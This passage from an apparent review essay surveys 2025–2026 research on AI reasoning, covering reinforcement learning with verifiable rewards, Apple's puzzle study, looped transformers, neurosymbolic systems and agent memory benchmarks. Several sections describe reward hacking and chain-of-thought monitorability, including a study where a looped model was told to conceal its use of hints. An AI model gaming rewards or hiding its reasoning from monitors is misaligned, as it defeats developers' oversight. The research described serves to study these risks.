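The largest gains have come where answers are easiest to check. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

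Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which Astra had found.

AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. It contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer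 check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to verifiable rewards, because the leading companies publish little about their training and the newer models have also had better pretraining and harnesses. Still, these results are far beyond what anyone got by prompting the chatbots of 2023 to think step by step.

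### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

In April 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that this kind of training taught models very little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, for *k* up to 1,024. In their view, a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts is already within its reach.

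In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics and tested it on other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but the trained model could solve fewer problems than the untrained one when both had many tries. The same pattern held for other models and for programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained version of one model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes to check for lucky guesses, and found at least one sound solution for most of these problems.

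They concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed their range. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, widened it. Guo and colleagues had taken a similar view of their own success. They thought the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code.

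Later work partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Most of the model's gain from a short training run came from better formatting. A further 2,000 steps, however, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

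Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@256 is bound to look bad after this kind of training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of answers the model gives. Most training goes to such problems, so overall pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve others.

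Chen and colleagues found that after training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. They then trained only on problems without a success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. The group-relative formula would give such problems no weight, but they score a failure as −1, so training can still push the model away from bad answers when every attempt fails. These results counter the claim that training adds nothing, although a model that fails 256 times might still have a success rate of around 1%, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably just very hard.

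The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of several difficulty ranges, and an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

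On problems within the range of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. The model also needed to have the basic skills before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when 1% of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems in that setting, but not when only 0.1% or none did.

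This is the best explanation of the conflicting results, because Zhang and colleagues controlled all of the training data. Their models had just 100 million weights and did only arithmetic, though, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models improved on both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher guided them on problems near or beyond their limits before reinforcement learning. That doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, since the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

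Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats an ability as new only if the untrained model could never show it, however many attempts it made. This standard is clear but very strict, because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough one.

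Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability p^t, if its errors are independent. Suppose an argument takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time before training. It can usually do any single step, but it will complete the whole argument only about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will complete the argument about 60% of the time.

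The proofs of 2026 fit this account. The solutions to open problems were not in the pretraining data, so the models must at least have combined known steps in new ways. No company has reported how often the same models would find these proofs without reasoning training, which is the comparison Yue and colleagues would want. But their narrower conclusion covers only small models and a few hundred steps of training, so it gives little reason to expect tight limits on what the method can achieve.

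### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once problems became hard enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, partly because models might already have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too.

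Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model V3. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each made 25 attempts at every level of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds had the same token budget. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

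Two findings suggested that the collapse reflected more than the difficulty of the problems. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers supplied the algorithm and the models only had to carry it out.

Critics quickly found faults in the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that listing moves tests the ability to produce long output more than reasoning. With 15 disks, the list has 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves about two tokens per move. When the critics asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk version with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens.

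Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by their main finding. The collapse began at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers were unimpressed by the programs because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

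Accumulating errors explain only part of the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If "almost every time" means 95%, and accuracy per move stayed the same, it should have solved the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves, about two-thirds of the time. It did much worse, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew. River Crossing is better evidence of weak reasoning, since 11 moves leave few chances for errors to accumulate.

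Apple's researchers were therefore right about the models they tested, but they went too far in suggesting that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking problems similar to one of Apple's four puzzles. Their reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the earlier models' reasoning had shrunk. Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against a general barrier, because those games require much more than following a memorised procedure.

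There is still disagreement over whether writing a program counts as solving the problem. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether a model can reason through many steps unaided, so a program would defeat the purpose of the test. Burnell and colleagues approach AGI by looking at what a whole system can do, and by that standard writing the program is a good solution.

### Tasks without an automatic check

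Guo and colleagues identified the main limit of their method as its need for a reliable way to check answers. A program can check a train's arrival time, for example, but not whether an essay is persuasive. They expected machines to surpass people on any problem with a reliable check, however hard it was. They had no such check for tasks such as writing, and they considered it an open problem how to scale up the method for those tasks.

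The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people or other models would rate higher. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its ordinary chat model, V3, had judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers also balanced the answers' lengths so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher just for being longer.

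Training with a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. A reward model scores some bad answers too highly, and over millions of attempts the model being trained will probably produce some of them. DeepSeek kept reward models out of the training for mathematics and code, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking. This stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that language models rate highly.

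Even a perfect check of the final answer can encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. In *HalluWorld*'s main test of questions about terminal records, the best models were right only 76.9% of the time when the correct response was "cannot determine". A final-answer check also rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which improved accuracy and reduced reward hacking. They could check the steps because they had generated the problems themselves and had the correct steps for each one. There are many good ways to write a business plan or a research proposal, and no list of correct steps to compare them with.

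## Building reasoning into the architecture

Training with verifiable rewards gets more reasoning out of a transformer without changing its architecture. The model still sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, and it can think for longer only by writing more. Some researchers have instead changed the architecture by dividing networks into parts that each learn one thing, letting networks repeat their internal calculations before producing a word, or connecting them to software that follows exact rules.

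### Modules and a shared workspace

The argument for dividing a network into parts starts from how networks fail when conditions change. Goyal and Bengio give the example of predicting how several balls will move in a box. Each ball moves independently except when it collides with another. In an ordinary network every part can influence every other part, so the network has to learn from data that most of these influences are irrelevant. It may learn this for the number of balls it trained on but make wrong predictions when there are three more.

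Goyal and Bengio would build the separation in. Having learned how one ball moves, the network could reuse the same module for all the others. Each piece of knowledge should also involve only a few variables, so that the probability of a whole situation is a product of small factors:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(S₁) · f₂(S₂) · … · f_m(S_m)

Here the x's are the variables that describe the situation, and each S is a small set of them. For a train journey, one factor might link the arrival time to the departure time and the length of the trip, while another links the fare to the day of the week. If engineering works slow the line down, only the first factor has to change, so the network could learn the new timings from a few examples without changing what it has learned about fares.

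The modules still have to exchange information, so Goyal and Bengio borrow global workspace theory from cognitive neuroscience. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain work in parallel and compete for access to a small shared memory, which broadcasts its contents to all of them. Goyal and Bengio suggest that this memory holds about as much as a single sentence. The limit explains why deliberate thought proceeds one step at a time, and it also pushes the modules towards a common code. A module that decides whether to leave a building needs to receive "there is a fire" in the same form whether another module detected smoke or flames.

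*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) had already turned part of this into a working network. Its designers split the network's memory into several modules, six in one experiment, each with its own weights and its own latent state. At every time step:

1. Each module uses attention to compare the new input with a blank input made of zeros. A module that scores the input at 2 and the blank at 0 puts 88% of its attention on the input, while one that scores the input at −1 puts only 27% there.
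2. The modules with the most attention on the input, say four of the six, become active and update their states. The others keep their states unchanged.
3. The active modules read from the states of the rest, again through attention.

One test was to recognise handwritten digits from a stream of pixels. The networks were trained on images 14 pixels wide and tested on images 19 pixels wide. The modular network got 73% right, against 52% for a standard recurrent network. With all six modules active at every step, it got 56%, so most of the advantage came from keeping some modules inactive at each step. A later version, in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), added a small shared memory that modules compete to write to.

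These were small experiments, and no developer is known to have built a leading language model this way. Bengio himself moved on to GFlowNets, networks that build a candidate solution piece by piece and learn to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its reward. By April 2022 he was giving a talk called "System 2 GFlowNets", according to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022).

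Goyal and Bengio give a good explanation of why the programme stalled. They describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise" and concede that their advantage may shrink when the dataset is very large. Developers then trained language models on trillions of words. Goyal and Bengio's prediction that scale alone would not be enough looks much less convincing after the results of 2026. Their argument that built-in assumptions reduce the data needed for learning has held up better, because nobody has shown that a large transformer can learn as much as a person from the same small amount of data.

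Many large language models contain modules of a kind in their mixture-of-experts layers, which are made up of small networks called "experts". *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion weights in which such a layer has 32 experts. Every token uses two of them, and a router picks six of the other 30 for each token. The design is meant to save computation, since the model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time.

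These experts differ from Goyal and Bengio's modules in almost everything except the selection. They keep no state of their own from one step to the next, the layer simply adds their outputs together, and no narrow workspace forces them to share a code. Nor does an expert have to correspond to anything a person would recognise as a subject. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialised in topics such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices seemed to follow syntax more than meaning. (Yann LeCun's proposed agent, with separate modules for perception, prediction and action, is closer to the original idea.)

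### Repeating layers before writing a word

Suppose a prompt lists, in scrambled order, which station follows which, and asks for the tenth stop after Leeds. The model has to find each stop before it can look up the next. A model's depth is the amount of step-by-step work it can do before producing a token (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A long enough chain of stations will exceed the depth of any fixed stack of layers. A reasoning model avoids this limit by writing down each station as it finds it.

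A looped transformer sends its latent state through the same layers more than once, which adds depth without adding weights. The primer *Recursive Transformers* traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

Huginn, a research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion weights, shows how the loop works. It has two layers that read the input, a block of four that repeats, and two that produce the output:

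e = P(x)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)
output = C(s_r)

Here x is the text, P is the reading layers, R is the repeated block and C is the output layers. The latent state s starts as random numbers and goes through the block r times. The block also receives e, the output of the reading layers, on every pass, so that information about the question is not lost over many passes. With 32 passes, the eight physical layers are equivalent in depth to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Because the number of passes varied during training, a user can choose it afterwards. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Huginn solved none with a single pass and about 42% with 32.

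*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes Coconut, which uses a different loop. It feeds the model's final latent state directly back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model first turns that state into a token. The model first learns from written solutions. Its trainers then replace the written steps with latent states, one step at a time, starting with the first.

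Coconut's latent reasoning helped with some problems and hurt with others. On ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a web of logical statements, Coconut scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for the same model with written reasoning, and used less than a third as many steps. On GSM8K, it scored 34.1%, against 42.9% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues argue that a written step commits the model to one path, while a latent state can keep several open. That would help in a search with many dead ends, but arithmetic usually has one right next step, and it helps to get that step exactly right.

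Two much smaller models from 2025 attracted more attention, because they did well on ARC Prize's grid puzzles without any pretraining on text. (ARC-AGI-1 in the table is the original, easier version of ARC-AGI-2.)

| Model | What repeats | Weights | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The final latent state returns as the next input | 124 million | ProsQA; GSM8K | 97.0%; 34.1% |
| Huginn | A block of four layers, 32 times | 3.5 billion | GSM8K | 42% |
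| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | A fast module inside a slow one, in up to 16 rounds | 27 million | ARC-AGI-1; ARC-AGI-2 | 40.3%; 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | A single two-layer network, in up to 16 rounds | 7 million | ARC-AGI-1; ARC-AGI-2 | 44.6%; 7.8% |

The brain inspired the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), built by the start-up Sapient Intelligence. A fast module works on details and updates several times for each update of a slow module, which is meant to plan. An outer loop runs both modules in rounds. After each round the model produces an answer, then starts the next round from the latent state it has reached and revises the answer. Training compares each round's answer with the correct one. The model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, above the 34.5% that Sapient Intelligence reported for OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger reasoning model.

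ARC Prize then tested which parts mattered in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On puzzles the developers had not seen, the model scored 32% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on the second. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop mattered far more, as allowing one revision instead of none added 13 points.

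Another ARC Prize test was more informative about generality. The developers had included the solved examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers, in the training data. When ARC Prize trained the model on those examples alone, the model still scored 31%, compared with 41% after full training. Most of its success therefore came from fitting the particular puzzles it would face rather than from skills learned on other puzzles.

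Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, reached a similar view of the hierarchy in *Less is More* (2025) and removed it. The Tiny Recursive Model has one small network, *f*, which keeps a current answer, *y*, and a latent state, *z*, that serves as its rough notes on the question, *x*:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z)

The network improves its notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. With about a quarter of the weights, it beat the hierarchical model on both sets of ARC puzzles and raised the score on very hard Sudokus from 55% to 87%, so the brain-inspired part of the earlier design was evidently not needed.

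The Tiny Recursive Model does this with only seven million weights, but it is a narrow system. It cannot read a sentence, and it needs training on a puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle. Large language models have also far surpassed its ARC-AGI-2 score. Still, the small models show that repeated revision can make up for a great deal of model size on problems whose whole state fits in a grid.

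### Loops in large language models

Looping is worth using in a general model only if it works better than other uses of the same computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing difficulty, which is that a developer with N times as much computation for pretraining usually does better by giving the model N times as many weights than by looping it N times. The paper's model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, uses two billion of them for each token, and goes through its layers twice. The paper reports that Loopie substantially outperforms ordinary transformers trained with the same computation. This is a fairer test than comparing models with equal numbers of weights, because a looped model does more computation with each weight.

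Two loops are far fewer than Huginn's 32, and much current research aims to make additional loops useful. *Looping Beyond Twice* proposes a method for mixture-of-experts models, tested at sizes from about 100 million to 1.7 billion weights. *LoopMTP* (2026) guides the loops by having the model predict several coming tokens in latent form. This raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by up to 8.08% over a model without loops, to 50.02%, and predictions of ordinary text kept improving with more loops.

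Adding loops doesn't increase the number of facts a model can store, however. *LoopMTP* notes that this capacity depends on the number of distinct weights, and cites evidence that looped models can be better at manipulating stored knowledge. Looping could therefore plausibly improve weak reasoning, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge or let a model retain information from earlier sessions.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that one of the leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apparently now uses looping, also called recurrent depth, in part of its design. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use so that the model's written reasoning stays legible. Kahn also cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Those savings are hard to reconcile with the difficulty Gao and colleagues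 describe, and they probably depend heavily on the task and the model's size.

It is unclear how much the loops contributed to Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*), while Astra's score was nearly perfect. But Astra's score depended partly on its harness, and the two models probably differ in many other ways. OpenAI has not published a comparison of Astra with and without the loops, which would settle the question.

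### Networks with symbolic partners

In a neurosymbolic hybrid, a neural network suggests something that might help solve a problem, and conventional software works out whether it does. The software can't make these difficult guesses, but it does exact work without mistakes.

The clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which joins a language model with 151 million weights to a deduction engine that applies the rules of geometry (Trinh et al., 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine first deduces everything it can from the problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

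A school theorem shows why the addition matters. The task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't deduce anything useful from the triangle alone. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC, and the line AD. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C must be equal. One could add endless points to a diagram, and earlier programs were bad at choosing a good one.

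To teach the model which constructions to add, Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million artificial theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an added construction. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best previous program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would solve about 26. The engine by itself solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, while GPT-4 solved none when asked to write complete proofs.

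Program search works similarly. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC puzzle, then ran them all and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's solved examples. This method solved half of a public set of puzzles, whereas the same model did badly when it wrote out the answers directly.

It is now less clear that a hybrid needs a special architecture. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad with general reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine. Models still use symbolic software when they write and run a program or check a proof in Lean, but they reach it through the harness. The exact rules have mostly become tools that a general model calls when it needs them. This takes less work than designing a new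 system for every subject, and it works with each new model.

### Unwritten reasoning in ordinary models

Even a transformer without loops does some reasoning in its latent states. A model that immediately answers a two-step question has to do both steps within its layers. The amount of this reasoning a model can do depends closely on how well it predicts text.

The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

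perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better when they have to answer without a chain of thought. Some changes of architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post, also gathers evidence that the two are strongly correlated.

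Running 32 layers twice gives a model the same depth as running 64 layers once, and better pretraining lets a model do more with the layers it has. Latent reasoning has therefore been growing as a by-product of larger and better-trained models, while designs such as Coconut and Huginn pursue it deliberately. This weakens the contrast between new architectures and ordinary scaling.

It also makes models harder to oversee, because developers read the chain of thought to catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. Wang and colleagues expect this monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. They add that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows.

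Loops may make models harder to monitor, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gave a small looped model hints and told it to conceal its use of them. Doubling the loops from four to eight cut the rate at which its written reasoning revealed the hint from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, but the effect was weaker or different on some other subjects. Overall, looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written with latent reasoning on mathematics and general questions. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internal states mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

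## Memory kept outside the weights

An agent with fixed weights might find out on Monday that a passenger hates early starts, but on Tuesday it will suggest the 06:05 departure again unless the harness has saved that preference.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning from experience with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores, e is the new experience, and U is the rule that turns the old θ and s into the new ones. With frozen weights, θ′ equals θ, so everything the agent learns has to be stored in s and loaded back into the context window when it is needed. Some methods change θ as well, but products such as OpenAI's Codex rely on stored memories and skills.

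### Five ways to carry experience forward

The simplest method is to keep everything in a long context. The harness adds each request, search result and reply to one record, and gives the model the whole record every time. Nothing is lost until the context window is full, but the record takes more compute to process as it grows. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a fuller window can also make the model slightly worse. A harness can make room by dropping the oldest messages, but if the passenger mentioned early starts in the first message, that information is lost first.

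Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary. This saves a lot of space, but the model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. If someone hates early starts except on Fridays, "prefers later trains" is a fair summary, but it will lead to the wrong booking on a Friday. The best time to compact also varies between models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, on a board-game test, when compaction began at 250,000 tokens rather than near the limit of the window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

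Retrieval keeps records in a separate store. When a request arrives, software searches the store and pastes the records that look most relevant into the context window. The store can be very large, but a record only helps if the search finds it. Suppose the request is for the cheapest train to London, and the store has a record that the passenger takes her son to school at eight, which rules out half the trains. The search may miss that record because it doesn't look much like the request.

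A model that writes its own notes selects what to keep and receives the notes again at the next step. The notes are short and people can read them, but their quality depends on how well the model selects and maintains their contents. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, examined the notes from Epoch AI's board-game test. It found contradictions that the models had never corrected, and irrelevant anecdotes where it expected long-term strategy.

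A skill is a saved procedure, such as a checklist or a program. In one test on the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. ARC Prize reports that for a maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. Such checks are useful because a saved procedure can become wrong when conditions change. For example, a booking script that assumes last year's fares may run without errors but give the wrong price.

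Until 2026 there were few good tests of these workarounds. Most memory tests measured whether a system could recall a fact from an old conversation, which is easier than using the fact to do the next task better.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience. In each of its six domains, an agent works through a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure.

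| Domain | Sequence | What an agent can learn on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 40 questions about product reviews | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Software engineering | 19 bug fixes in two projects | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which channels belong to transmitters that are silent for now |
| Epidemiology | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | Which factors predict survival across five differently biased studies |
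| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates that persist as the visible store changes |

The structure has to be something a model could not have learned in pretraining. Any good model can write a database query, but it can't have learned beforehand that this particular database stores electronics prices in cents and all others in dollars. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems would help with later ones.

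In the database task, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer after *q* queries scores 1 − *q*/15 and a wrong one scores 0, so an agent that remembers the layout scores higher. After question 20 the layout changes. One change adds a column of updated electronics prices and leaves the old column in place. An agent that reuses its old query gets an outdated price and no error message.

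A high score could still reflect general skill instead of learning. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system in two ways. The stateful version kept its memory from one problem to the next, and the stateless version started every problem afresh. The normalised gain is the difference between their average rewards, divided by the room the stateless version had left for improvement:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

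Suppose a system earns a reward of 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its memory, out of a maximum of 1.0. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 gains only 0.10, but its normalised gain is 50% because it had only 0.20 left to gain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%, with plain context, which means that it kept its whole history in the context window. The table compares this with other kinds of memory for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested most widely. Mem0 retrieved the ten most relevant memories at each step, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are commercial programming harnesses that compact long conversations automatically.

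| Model | Memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard, November 2026 | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
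| GPT-5.4 | Playbook (ACE) | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of the notepad and the playbook but less clear for retrieval. With GPT-5.4, retrieval and plain context had almost identical gains in the paper, with wide margins of error, and retrieval is now slightly ahead on the leaderboard. It is safer to conclude that no memory system clearly beat keeping everything in context. The test sequences were also short, which favoured plain context. An agent that worked for a year would produce a far longer record, most of which would not fit in the context window.

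The best type of memory depends on the task. With GPT-5.4, retrieval added 12.9 points to the total over the 40 database questions, while plain context added 8.3. In radio monitoring, plain context added 26.4 points over 90 scans and retrieval added 14.0. One likely reason is that a database question usually needs one or two facts about the layout, whereas a good radio report needs every channel seen so far.

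Memory can also hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the game's standard unit of betting) with a notepad and 317 when it started each hand afresh. The sales task shows how this can happen. One agent decided from its latest score that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It had years of evidence about this market but gave more weight to the latest score than to all the rest.

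In the epidemiology task, an agent didn't apply useful information it had. By the fifteenth dataset, it had seen earlier studies that measured family history, cognitive test scores and other relevant factors. The new dataset lacked these factors, so the agent decided that the 28 patient groups based on them "don't apply here" and gave every group the same survival estimates.

Gain should be read together with reward, because a system can improve a lot and still perform badly. In epidemiology, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems but also the lowest score. Its predictions were worse than using each study's average, and without the notes they were worse still.

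The results are also getting old. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's live leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original 12 systems, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Until those exist, nobody can say whether a person would gain far more than 25%.

### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI has tested newer models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, which models are unlikely to have memorised because it is obscure. An agent plays ten times, and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. Between playthroughs, it can carry specific lessons forward only through its notes and its compacted context. Epoch AI measures learning as the model's score in this ten-playthrough run minus its score when it gets just two playthroughs, both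 of which count.

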